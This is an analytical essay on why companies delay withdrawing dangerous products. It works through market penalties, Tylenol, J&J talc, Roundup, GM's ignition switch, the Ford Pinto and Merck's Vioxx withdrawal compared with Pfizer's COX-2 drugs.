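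### Penalties for delay and penalties for disclosure

A large fall in the share price can discourage managers from announcing a danger, just as the fear of new lawsuits can.

Suppose announcing a danger today would cost shareholders $1 billion, while having it discovered later would cost them $1.5 billion because the concealment would also come out. Keeping quiet would then be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was below two-thirds. If investors did not punish concealment at all, keeping quiet would be cheaper on average unless discovery was certain. A heavy penalty speeds up withdrawals only if it falls mainly on companies that waited.

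The evidence on this is mixed. In Yubo Chen and colleagues' study of 153 consumer-goods recalls, shareholders lost money when the company acted before any reported incident but not when it acted afterwards. This may not mean that markets penalize early action, because the study measured losses on a single day. When companies acted later, investors may already have sold their shares after the first injuries became public, and a fair comparison would include those earlier losses.

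Other results in the review by Astvansh and colleagues support the opposite conclusion. In the sample of 105 car recalls, shareholders lost more when NHTSA had initiated the recall than when the manufacturer had. In the sample of 612, longer official investigations before the recall were associated with larger losses. Investors may have been punishing delay, but long investigations may also concern worse defects.

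Investors' reactions also depend on the remedy. In *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, Davidson and Worrell (1992) studied products other than cars and found larger losses when companies replaced the product or refunded the price. So investors seem to react worst to the remedies that do most to get a dangerous product out of people's homes, probably because these cost more and suggest a more serious fault.

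Investors in A. H. Robins reacted first to news of a danger and then to news of a withdrawal. The company sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to dangerous infections. According to the Federal Trade Commission paper, Robins's shares lost 18 percent around 29 May 1974, when the problem became public, and another 11 percent around 28 June, when the company stopped selling the device. A company that withdraws a product while its own evidence of danger is still secret takes both losses at once, as Merck did when its shares fell by more than a quarter on the day it withdrew Vioxx.

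Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, uses recall data and share prices to estimate how well reputation works. In the model, customers can't hold a company to a promised level of quality. They treat a defect as a sign that the company made too little effort, so its prices and value drop, then recover until the next defect. Jovanovic estimates that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a firm's value, and that the resulting benefit to society is only 26 percent of what it could be. So even a real penalty for defects may leave quality far too low. Jovanovic proposes a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy. That could backfire where managers can choose whether to announce a defect, because the tax would give them more reason to stay silent.

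### The Tylenol poisonings of 1982

People who think that markets reward prompt action most often cite Tylenol, a core Johnson & Johnson product. In 1982 it was the leading painkiller in the United States, with 35 percent of the market, and it supplied roughly a sixth of the company's profit.

Between 29 September and 1 October, seven people in and around Chicago died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The poisoner had apparently taken bottles from shops, tampered with the capsules and returned the bottles to the shelves. Nobody has been convicted of the murders.

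Johnson & Johnson first recalled the affected batches and stopped its advertising. On 1 October the mayor of Chicago ordered Tylenol off the city's shelves, and the FDA warned people not to take the capsules. On 5 October, after a report of strychnine in capsules in California, the company recalled Tylenol capsules nationwide. Most accounts put the recall at about 31 million bottles. The Federal Trade Commission paper, using a *Wall Street Journal* report from that October, gives 22 million units, perhaps because it counts only the extra-strength capsules.

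According to the same report, recalling and destroying the capsules would cost about $50 million. New packaging, television advertising and other efforts to win back customers would cost another $50 million. Over ten trading days, the company's shares lost nearly 16 percent relative to the market, or about $1.2 billion.

Tylenol's market share fell just as quickly, from 35 to 5 percent, Polinsky and Shavell report. Within weeks Johnson & Johnson brought the capsules back in tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol. By Christmas Tylenol's share had recovered to 24 percent. After another woman died from a poisoned capsule in New York State in 1986, the company stopped selling over-the-counter capsules and offered solid caplets instead.

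The nationwide recall was not a free choice in the sense of degree 5, because a city had already banned the product, the FDA had warned against it and customers were throwing it away. But the company went further than the Chicago authorities could require, and it acted within a week. Degree 3 seems about right. The company did move before any wider official demand, but the public was already too alarmed for that to be a very convincing case for degree 4.

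The Tylenol case is much weaker evidence about companies that discover a fault of their own. Goldberg and Zipursky object that Tylenol's lost sales followed a crime, not a safety problem with the product. The deaths were on the evening news before Johnson & Johnson knew the cause, so it had nothing to hide. It could recall the product without admitting a mistake or revealing a secret to victims' lawyers. New packaging also made the same painkiller safe to sell again, so the company lost a few weeks of sales and some customers but kept the product.

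The Tylenol case shows that customers can leave a product within days, and that many come back if the company deals with the danger quickly. A manager who knew of a similar danger before the public did might conclude either that a fast recall saves the brand or that public knowledge of a danger can wipe out most of the brand's sales in a week.

### Johnson & Johnson's baby powder

The same company's talc-based baby powder is a harder test, because the alleged harm is cancer that appears many years after use. Thousands of people have claimed that the powder gave them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs, either because the talc contained asbestos or because talc itself was harmful. Johnson & Johnson has always said that the powder was safe and contained no asbestos.

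Darlene Coker, a Texas woman with mesothelioma, sued in 1997 but dropped her case two years later without obtaining the company's records of its talc tests. In 2009 Deane Berg of South Dakota sued over ovarian cancer. The jury found the company negligent in 2013 but awarded her nothing.

Later juries awarded far more. In July 2018, one in St. Louis awarded 22 women $4.69 billion, which an appeals court cut to about $2.1 billion in 2020. In December 2018, Reuters reported that some tests from the 1970s to the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos in the company's talc. The company's shares fell by about 10 percent that day. In October 2019, after the FDA found traces of asbestos in one bottle, the company recalled a single batch of about 33,000 bottles.

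In May 2020 Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling its talc powder in the United States and Canada, where it faced more than 19,000 lawsuits. It cited falling demand, which it blamed on changing habits and misinformation about safety. Shops could sell their remaining bottles. The company kept selling the powder in other countries until 2023, when it switched to cornstarch worldwide.

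The North American withdrawal belongs at degree 3, as it came 23 years after Coker's lawsuit and more than ten years after Berg's. Lawsuits brought documents to light, and news stories based on them drove customers away, much as Goldberg and Zipursky would expect. The company also gave up little, since the product made up around half a percent of its US consumer health sales and cornstarch powder was already on the market.

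This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that courts make companies act in time. If the plaintiffs are right, families kept using a cancer-causing powder for decades while the first cases failed or ended without damages. But the company may be right, in which case lawsuits helped to end the sale of a safe product. That possibility matters because a large award does not settle whether a product is safe. Juries decide whether a particular person should receive money, often from conflicting expert evidence.

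The withdrawal did not end the litigation either, because most claims concern powder that people had already used. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to settle the claims through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary, offering up to about $9 billion. Courts rejected all three attempts, the last in March 2025, and the company returned to fighting individual cases. By the end of that year, more than 67,000 people had claims pending. In December 2025, a Baltimore jury awarded one woman more than $1.5 billion, and the company said it would appeal.

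### Bayer's weedkiller

Lawsuits came faster against Roundup, a weedkiller based on the chemical glyphosate. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as probably causing cancer in humans. Later that year, users with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, began suing Roundup's maker, Monsanto. The US Environmental Protection Agency has disagreed with the classification, and Monsanto and its later owner Bayer have consistently said Roundup is safe.

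Bayer bought Monsanto for $63 billion in June 2018. Two months later, a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, and Bayer's shares fell by more than 10 percent on the next trading day. Courts later reduced the award to about $20 million. In June 2020 the company agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to resolve most of the existing claims and prepare for future ones.

In July 2021, about six years after the first lawsuits, Bayer announced that it would replace glyphosate in the products it sold to American home gardeners, starting in 2023. It set aside another $4.5 billion for claims. The company said it was making the change only to reduce the risk of lawsuits, not because it had any doubts about safety. The new products began replacing the old ones in 2023.

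This is an unusually clear case of degree 3, because Bayer itself named lawsuits as the reason. But it kept selling glyphosate to farmers, who use far more of it. Home gardeners had brought more than 90 percent of the claims and accounted for only a small part of sales, so Bayer could remove the main source of future lawsuits at a modest cost and keep its core product.

A company that believed glyphosate caused cancer would have had little reason to stop selling it for home use but keep selling it to farmers. Farmers and farm workers may handle much more of it than someone who sprays a driveway twice a year. The decision makes sense as a response to legal risk, and it is consistent with Bayer's statement that it considers the chemical safe. It also shows that a company responding to liability can reduce its expected damages without reducing the exposure of the people who use a product most.

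Bayer still faced lawsuits over glyphosate after settling old claims and changing its garden products. In 2025 it warned that it might stop making glyphosate if it could not contain the lawsuits. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to consider whether federal pesticide law blocks claims that Roundup's label should have warned of cancer. The following month, Monsanto proposed a class settlement of up to $7.25 billion, paid over as long as 21 years, for current and future claims. If Bayer did stop making glyphosate, lawsuits would have ended a core product more than a decade after the first claim, while the company still insisted that the product was safe.

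## The view that companies fail to recognise the danger

Often nobody in a company knows that its product is dangerous, although both views so far assume that somebody does and then decides what to do about it. The warning signs may be spread over several departments, ambiguous, or filed under a heading unrelated to safety. On this view, companies rarely withdraw dangerous products early because they rarely recognise the danger in time.

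Even a company that expects to pay for all the harm it does can keep selling a dangerous product if it underestimates that harm. The product in the earlier example causes $2 billion of harm a year. If managers believe the figure is $0.2 billion, they will keep selling in good faith, because they expect five more years of sales to leave the company $4 billion ahead after compensating every victim in full.

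### How warning signs get lost

Large companies divide up the work, which spreads the evidence of a danger across different employees. At a carmaker, one engineer reads customer complaints, another examines crashed cars, and a lawyer settles the claims. Each may see something mildly worrying and assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

A company can also miss a hazard because of how its staff categorise reports. Suppose a fault in a car leads to 40 reports, and the company investigates any category that reaches 20. If staff file eight reports under each of five categories, such as brakes, steering and airbags, nobody investigates. General Motors (GM) had a database that sorted incidents into 24 categories, none for the ignition switch, so reports of a faulty switch could fall under at least five, according to an investigator's finding quoted by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group.

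Some evidence is ambiguous even when one person sees all of it. A few extra heart attacks among thousands of patients may be due to chance, and people still dispute how early Merck could have detected the risk from Vioxx.

People also get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed seven crew members. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found damaged seals after earlier flights, they analysed the damage, concluded that the seals had enough safety margin and approved more flights. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look more acceptable, until the seals failed on an unusually cold morning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly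 followed their procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

Finally, people tend to defend their own earlier decisions. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, business students played executives allocating a research budget. When a division did badly, students who had chosen to fund it later gave it more money than students who had inherited that choice. An engineer who approved a part has a similar reason to treat complaints about it as minor.

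### What GM's engineers saw

In February 2014 GM began recalling small cars because of an ignition switch it had first sold in 2002. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, according to the *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) to a Senate subcommittee. But his law firm also represented GM in its dealings with prosecutors, so it is useful to check his report against the facts GM later admitted in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

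GM's specification required a twist of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from "Run" to "Accessory", about the force of a half-kilogram weight hanging three centimetres from the centre of the lock. In tests in 2001 and early 2002, the ignition switch repeatedly fell short. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of it, approved it anyway and told the supplier he was "tired of the switch from hell".

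As a result, a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the car off while it was moving. The engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags stopped working. Weinstein and Wild explain in *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study* that GM had designed the airbags not to inflate with the ignition off, so that they would not injure people in parked cars.

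Drivers complained almost immediately, first about the Saturn Ion and then about the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in 2004. GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004 and five more over the following years. It closed the first in March 2005 without changing anything, because none of the fixes represented "an acceptable business case". One fix that GM rejected, a different key head, would have cost less than a dollar a car. In June 2005 two of GM's safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch the car off. Soon afterwards, GM told a newspaper that it did not consider this a safety issue.

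The company's engineers had classed the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience" because they reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. Valukas told the senators that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would also fail. Treating the stalls as an inconvenience let the engineers reject a fix because of its cost, which they could not have done with a safety defect. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager disagreed. He thought that suddenly losing power steering and brakes was itself a potential safety problem and wanted a remedy regardless of cost, but his colleagues overruled him.

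### The part that changed without a new number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number, contrary to GM's normal practice. This misled colleagues for years. Investigators saw that airbags were failing in Cobalts from the 2005 to 2007 model years but not in later ones. Since all the cars seemed to have the same switch, they looked for other explanations. DeGiorgio denied under oath that he had changed the switch, and has said he does not remember doing so. But a few other engineers knew about the change, and one recorded it in an internal note in March 2007.

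Outsiders connected the ignition switch in GM's Cobalt to its airbag failures before GM did. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, investigated a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers in a Cobalt whose airbags had not inflated. He found the ignition in the accessory position, looked up similar complaints to the government, and found GM's bulletin to dealers about the switch. He had made the connection by February 2007, and a team from Indiana University made it that April. GM had a copy of Young's report in its files in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

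GM's engineers made the connection in spring 2012, when one of them noticed how easily a key turned while they were examining old Cobalts in a salvage yard. A colleague got scales for weighing fish from a bait shop to measure the force. In April 2013 a lawyer suing GM over another fatal crash showed DeGiorgio X-rays of an early switch and a late one with a visibly longer plunger.

GM still did not decide on a recall until 31 January 2014. The first recall covered 619,122 cars, according to GM's consent order with NHTSA (2014). After criticism that it had left out other models with the same switch, GM expanded the recall to about 2.6 million cars.

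GM acknowledged 15 deaths, but it counted only crashes in which the ignition switch may have kept the front airbags from inflating. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a toll of at least 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor. In return, federal prosecutors deferred charges of fraud and of concealing the defect, and agreed to drop them after three years if GM kept to the agreement.

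### How much of the delay was ignorance?

GM's managers seem not to have understood the danger in the early years. Internal slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) put the cost of a remedy at $14.2 million for key inserts or $37.7 million for new switches. Even a 5 percent chance of a $900 million penalty, an expected cost of $45 million, would have justified the more expensive repair. The eventual recall was larger and cost more, but in 2005 GM could have changed the keys on new cars for less than a dollar each, and a company that knew the facts and followed the decision rule would have done so.

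Other evidence makes GM's staff look less innocent. In 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin about the switch. A senior manager in the group that investigated safety problems kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. He knew that customers would use that word, and a dealer who searched for it would not find the bulletin. If he thought stalls were harmless, he had less reason to hide them, though he may simply have wanted to avoid a dispute. NHTSA had agreed that stalls were not necessarily safety defects. Over the next nine years, only about 430 customers received the key inserts that the bulletin recommended.

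GM had also treated stalling as a safety defect in other models. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) points out that in May 2004, six months before the first inquiry into the switch, GM's senior committees approved a recall of two sport utility models for stalling. When GM recalled Cobalts in March 2010 for an unrelated steering fault, it acknowledged that losing power steering was enough to make a car defective, and it already knew that the switch could cause the same loss. So even if the engineers honestly missed the link to the airbags, it is hard to see why they kept classing the stalls as an inconvenience.

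Ignorance does not explain the last 20 months of GM's delay. By spring 2012, GM's safety director and a senior safety lawyer knew that the switch could disable airbags. The law gave the company five working days to report a known safety defect. Instead, staff kept the matter outside the normal recall process while they looked for an affordable remedy, arranged for parts and tried to explain why only older cars had the fault. Another person died while GM was preparing the recall. In November 2013, GM told NHTSA that in 2012 it had taken an average of 84 days between identifying a problem and carrying out a recall.

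The recall best fits degree 3 on the scale of compulsion, because lawsuits exposed the changed part and NHTSA did not yet know about the defect. GM did not give up any products, since it had stopped making all the affected models by 2010.

### The Ford Pinto and its famous memo

The Ford Pinto is the best-known case of a company supposedly selling a product it knew was dangerous. Ford introduced the small car in 1970 after developing it in about 25 months, compared with an industry average of 43. It had to cost no more than $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. The fuel tank sat between the rear axle and the bumper. When Ford crash-tested 11 cars from behind, eight of the tanks ruptured dangerously. The other three were in cars that engineers had modified to protect the tank. Dennis Gioia, who worked on recalls at Ford in the 1970s and later became a management professor, gives these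 details in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013), an essay first published in 1992.

In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones (1977) accused Ford of selling the car after weighing its customers' lives against the cost of a repair. It printed figures from an internal Ford memo on fires caused by fuel leaks:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | 36.00 |
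| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | 12.06 |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | 1.47 |
| **Benefits** | | | **49.53** |
| Cars to change | 11 million | $11 | 121.00 |
| Light trucks to change | 1.5 million | $11 | 16.50 |
| **Costs** | | | **137.50** |

According to the memo, the change would save $49.5 million and cost $137 million, nearly three times as much. On these figures, it would be worth making only if each death prevented were valued at more than about $690,000.

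Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that these sums did not persuade Ford to leave the Pinto's tank alone and pay the victims instead, as the popular version has it. Ford prepared the memo for NHTSA as part of an argument about a proposed safety rule. It concerned leaks when cars roll over, while the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were the cars and light trucks sold in the United States by all manufacturers. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own figure for the cost of a death to society, not an estimate of what Ford might have to pay a family in court. The dates do not fit the popular version either, since Ford wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale.

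Schwartz still found fault with Ford, which had seen bad crash results and turned down changes that would have protected the tank. Gioia writes that one of these changes would have cost $11 a car, but he may have taken that figure from the memo, since he repeats the popular reading of it. By his account, Ford also worried about losing boot space and believed that safety did not sell. Ford was choosing between safety and cost, even without a document that put a dollar value on the victims.

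Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford ever decided to sell an unsafe car. In their view, the Pinto resulted from separate parts of the company routinely doing their own jobs.

### The recall coordinator who drove a Pinto

As a student, Gioia had protested against the Vietnam War and criticised big business. In 1973, a year after joining Ford, he became its field recall coordinator. He oversaw about 100 recalls at a time and decided which new problems to put forward.

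He looked for faults that occurred often or had an obvious cause, and he found neither in the Pinto. There were only a few reports of cars burning after slow collisions. Then he saw a burned-out Pinto at a company depot and was shocked enough to bring the case to his department. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered, and everyone, including him, voted against a recall.

Gioia explains this with the psychological idea of a script, a learned routine for recognising a familiar situation and responding to it. His script let him sort hundreds of reports quickly, but it did not include ethical considerations, and he had learned to suppress his emotions to do the job. He drove a Pinto throughout this time and later sold it to his sister, which is better evidence of his sincerity than any defence he could have written almost 20 years later.

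The script explains the first vote better than the second. The recall office later learned about Ford's crash tests, and the group reconsidered. It compared the Pinto with other small cars and found them all bad, with the Pinto slightly the worst. Gioia voted against a recall again, this time knowing that people would probably die. The group had recognised a danger and judged it normal for a small car. By that standard, no company would recall a product for a danger that its rivals' products share.

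Gioia left Ford in 1975. After the Mother Jones article, NHTSA opened an investigation, and early in 1978 a jury awarded a burned Pinto passenger $125 million in punitive damages, though the courts later took away most of that award. That year NHTSA determined that the car was defective, and Ford reluctantly recalled the 1971 to 1976 models before the agency could order it to, which puts the recall at degree 2. According to a Center for Auto Safety document, six more people died in Pinto fires after rear impacts in the weeks between the recall announcement on 9 June and the arrival of repair parts. Ford kept selling new Pintos, already modified to meet a new federal standard, until 1980.

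### When not knowing pays

At a House hearing on GM's ignition switch in June 2014, the chairman, Tim Murphy, concluded that the company's staff were "either incompetent or intentionally indifferent" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). It can be difficult to tell which, because a company can make bad news hard to find even if nobody means to hide a particular danger.

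Fear of lawsuits can make it harder for a company to recognise a danger. Some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any, according to Valukas's report, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Ford's legal office banned the word "problem" even from service bulletins, so staff wrote "condition" instead. Such practices make it harder for opponents to prove what the company knew, but also for engineers elsewhere in the company to learn that something is wrong.

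Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for faults. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a dangerous fault, which would then require a $40 million recall. If the company doesn't inspect, outsiders will discover any such fault half the time, and the company will then have to carry out the recall. Inspecting therefore costs $5 million on average, compared with $2 million for not inspecting.

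Now add a $900 million fine for companies that *knew* about a fault and hid it. The company still saves money by not inspecting, because it can't be fined for what it never found out. If the fine also applies to a company that *should have known*, not inspecting costs an average of $47 million, and the inspection is easily worth its price. (All these figures are invented except the fine, which matches GM's payment.)

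Several kinds of evidence help to separate honest failure from avoidance. A company making honest mistakes should class some inconveniences as dangers, as well as some dangers as inconveniences. NHTSA officials told GM in July 2013 that it tended to focus on proving that an issue was *not* a safety defect. Another kind of evidence is whether staff ran quick tests that could have settled the matter. GM's investigators spent years trying to explain the difference between older and newer Cobalts, though they could have taken apart a switch from each in an afternoon. That alone could be incompetence, particularly as the unchanged part number had misled them. It would look more like avoidance if they had routinely run such tests when any fault they found would be cheap to fix.

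The best test is probably how quickly a company acts once the cause is clear, because confusion can no longer excuse the delay. GM was slow even then. Its failure to understand the airbags until 2012 looks largely genuine, but its reluctance to call stalls dangerous looks less innocent, and its delay at the end looks deliberate.

Companies that honestly fail to recognise a danger need better ways to detect it. They can make complaint records searchable, require a new part number whenever a part changes, and give one person both the evidence and the authority to act. GM's monitor, for example, reviewed how the company passed evidence from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015). These measures cost little compared with a recall, but they won't help much if managers would ignore what they learned.

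If companies avoid learning about dangers, the remedy is stronger penalties, particularly for companies that should have known. American criminal law provided few such penalties in GM's case. Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a vehicle defect, so prosecutors relied on general laws against concealment and fraud. They charged GM only for its conduct from spring 2012 onwards, when its staff demonstrably knew of the defect. GM faced no charges for the decade when its engineers failed to identify the defect, even though a state trooper was able to do so.

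## Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx

On 30 September 2004 the American drug company Merck stopped selling Vioxx, a painkiller that had brought in $2.5 billion the year before. Some people remember the withdrawal as responsible behaviour and others as the end of a long denial, and both views have some merit. Merck received its first strong warning sign in March 2000 and kept selling the drug for four and a half years. On 23 September 2004 it received much better evidence and withdrew the drug a week later.

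### A painkiller that was easier on the stomach

Ibuprofen, naproxen and similar painkillers block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and makes blood platelets stick together. Blocking both relieves pain but can cause ulcers and bleeding. Each year in the United States, these side effects put more than 100,000 people in hospital and killed about 16,500, according to estimates that Bombardier, Laine and colleagues cite in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 and largely leaves COX-1 alone.

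The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. The safety data covered about 5,000 patients and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

Merck paid for a trial called VIGOR to prove that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Researchers in 22 countries randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take Vioxx or naproxen, for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose was 50 milligrams a day, twice the maximum the FDA had approved for long-term use. Fifty-six patients on Vioxx had a perforation, blockage, bleed or ulcer, compared with 121 on naproxen.

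But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

### Merck's explanation

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of a heart attack or naproxen lowered it. Both explanations were biologically plausible. Naproxen, like aspirin but unlike Vioxx, makes platelets less sticky. Blocking COX-2, as Vioxx does, can raise blood pressure and reduce prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots.

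Merck preferred the explanation that naproxen protected the heart. Bombardier and colleagues, some of whom worked for Merck, described the results in a way that fit this explanation, reporting that heart attacks were less common on naproxen than on Vioxx. For protection by naproxen to explain the whole difference between the drugs, it would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks (16 out of 20). Critics pointed out that this would make it about three times as effective as aspirin.

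Merck disclosed the overall result in a press release in March 2000 and sent the trial to the FDA that June. An FDA advisory committee discussed it in February 2001, and in September 2001 the agency sent Merck a letter objecting that the company's promotion of Vioxx played down the heart attacks. The new safety information reached the drug's label in April 2002, 22 months after Merck submitted the trial. According to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, the label left open whether the result was due to chance, naproxen or Vioxx.

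Comparing Vioxx with a placebo was the obvious way to find out. Gilmartin later told the American broadcaster PBS that Merck was already running such a trial. The trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel called polyps, and also tracked heart attacks and strokes. It began enrolling patients in February 2000, a month before the VIGOR results, so Merck can't have started it in response to them.

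APPROVe was also poorly suited to showing quickly whether the drug harmed the heart, because it excluded anyone who had recently had a heart attack. CNN reported that Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, thought Merck should have studied people with both arthritis and heart disease, because complications would have appeared earliest in them. In August 2001, he and his colleagues had called for a trial of the drug's effects on the heart.

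### The last week of September 2004

In APPROVe, 1,287 people with a history of polyps took 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, and 1,299 took a placebo. Treatment was meant to last three years. A committee that did not know who was taking Vioxx decided which reported events were genuine.

*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a ratio of 1.92 (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). There were 21 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and nine in the placebo group. Ten people died in each group.

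Merck repeatedly stressed that the two groups had looked alike for the first 18 months. That would help explain why nobody had noticed the danger earlier, and would help Merck in court against people who had taken Vioxx for only a few months. The evidence for this delay in risk was weaker than Merck suggested. Bresalier and colleagues found the pattern by looking back at the data, and heart failure and related problems had become more common on Vioxx after about five months. The journal corrected the paper in 2006 because the statistical test it described did not show a significant change in risk over time.

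The trial's outside investigators told Merck on the evening of Thursday 23 September that the trial's safety board recommended stopping it. The trial had no formal stopping rule, so the recommendation was a judgement. Peter Kim, Merck's head of research, looked at the data the next morning and called Gilmartin, who says he told Kim to think only about patients' safety. By Gilmartin's account, "there was no debate" among the managers or the board of directors once they had seen the results. Merck announced the withdrawal the following Thursday.

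Gilmartin gave this account while lawyers were preparing large numbers of claims against Merck, so he had good reason to describe the week favourably, but the dates are not in dispute.

### Whether anyone forced Merck to stop

On the day of the withdrawal, the FDA wrote that Merck had decided "independent of input from FDA". The agency had not requested a recall and had not yet studied the data as closely as Merck had.

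Merck's realistic alternative to withdrawing Vioxx was to publish the APPROVe results and keep selling the drug with a stronger warning. It could not have kept the results quiet, because the trial was due to finish about two months later and the FDA and medical journals would then have expected them. Gilmartin said at the press conference that he believed Merck could keep selling the drug with a stronger warning, according to CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004). He later told PBS that "there was a case to be made for keeping Vioxx on the market". Merck decided against it because patients had other drugs to choose from and the risk was now known.

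William Federman, a lawyer whose firm sued Merck after the announcement, believed the company would have kept the drug on the market if it could have. The best evidence against him is the vote of an FDA advisory panel at a three-day meeting in February 2005. All 32 members agreed that Vioxx and two similar drugs increased the risk to the heart, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Now Reviewing Panel's Nod to COX-2s*. They still voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market.

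Ten of the 32 panel members had been paid consultants to companies that made these drugs. The Columbia Journalism Review, citing The New York Times, noted that they voted 9 to 1 for Vioxx's return and that without them the panel would have voted 14 to 8 against it. The vote is therefore poor evidence that Vioxx was safe enough to sell, but better evidence that Merck could have been allowed to sell it anyway, because consultants with such ties regularly sat on FDA panels and their votes counted. More than a third of the members without such ties also voted for Vioxx's return.

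FDA officials did not rule out a return either. John Jenkins of the FDA said the agency had discussed this with Merck, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market*. That April, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005) recommended that the agency carefully review any proposal from Merck to resume sales, but Merck never brought the drug back.

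The panel voted almost five months after the withdrawal, so Merck could not have relied on the vote. In September 2004 Merck's managers said that a new label would probably have been enough, and the vote suggests they were right, though they may have feared a much harsher response from the FDA at the time.

### How Pfizer responded to similar evidence

Pfizer, which sold two drugs of the same type, Celebrex and Bextra, soon faced much the same choice. On 17 December 2004 it announced that a trial of Celebrex for preventing polyps had ended early because of heart attacks and similar events (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). The table compares that trial with Merck's two. The Celebrex figures come from NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, and leave out a third group, who took a higher dose. The trials counted different kinds of event, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

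| Trial | Comparison | Events counted | On the drug | On the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Vioxx 50 mg a day and naproxen | Heart attacks | 20 of 4,047 (0.5%) | 4 of 4,029 (0.1%) |
| APPROVe | Vioxx 25 mg a day and placebo | Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events | 46 of 1,287 (3.6%) | 26 of 1,299 (2.0%) |
| Celebrex polyp trial | Celebrex 200 mg twice a day and placebo | Heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular deaths | 16 of 685 (2.3%) | 7 of 679 (1.0%) |

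Pfizer agreed to suspend advertising Celebrex to consumers while the FDA looked at the data, according to *FDA recommends limiting COX-2 inhibitors use*, but it kept selling the drug. Pfizer could point to conflicting evidence. A nearly identical trial had found almost no extra risk, and a trial in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease had found none. Merck could have made a similar argument, because two placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx in people with early Alzheimer's disease had found no significant difference in heart attacks and strokes.

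Pfizer was, if anything, under more pressure than Merck had been, because the Vioxx withdrawal had drawn attention to every drug of this type. Yet Pfizer kept Celebrex on the market despite a bad trial result and public alarm, which makes it less likely that Merck had no choice but to withdraw Vioxx.

The comparison is imperfect, though. Merck already had results from VIGOR that agreed with APPROVe's. It also had a possible replacement in Arcoxia, a newer drug that it sold in 47 countries and hoped to introduce in the United States. That made Vioxx easier to give up, although the FDA later refused to approve Arcoxia, in 2007.

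The outcome for Bextra was different. It could cause rare but life-threatening skin reactions, it had roughly doubled the risk of serious heart problems and strokes in patients recovering from bypass surgery, and nobody had shown that it worked better than older drugs. Jenkins and Seligman recommended that the FDA ask Pfizer to withdraw it voluntarily. If Pfizer refused, the agency would issue a notice offering the company a hearing, the first step towards formally removing the drug from the market. The FDA made the request in April 2005 and Pfizer complied, which puts the withdrawal at degree 2 on the scale of compulsion.

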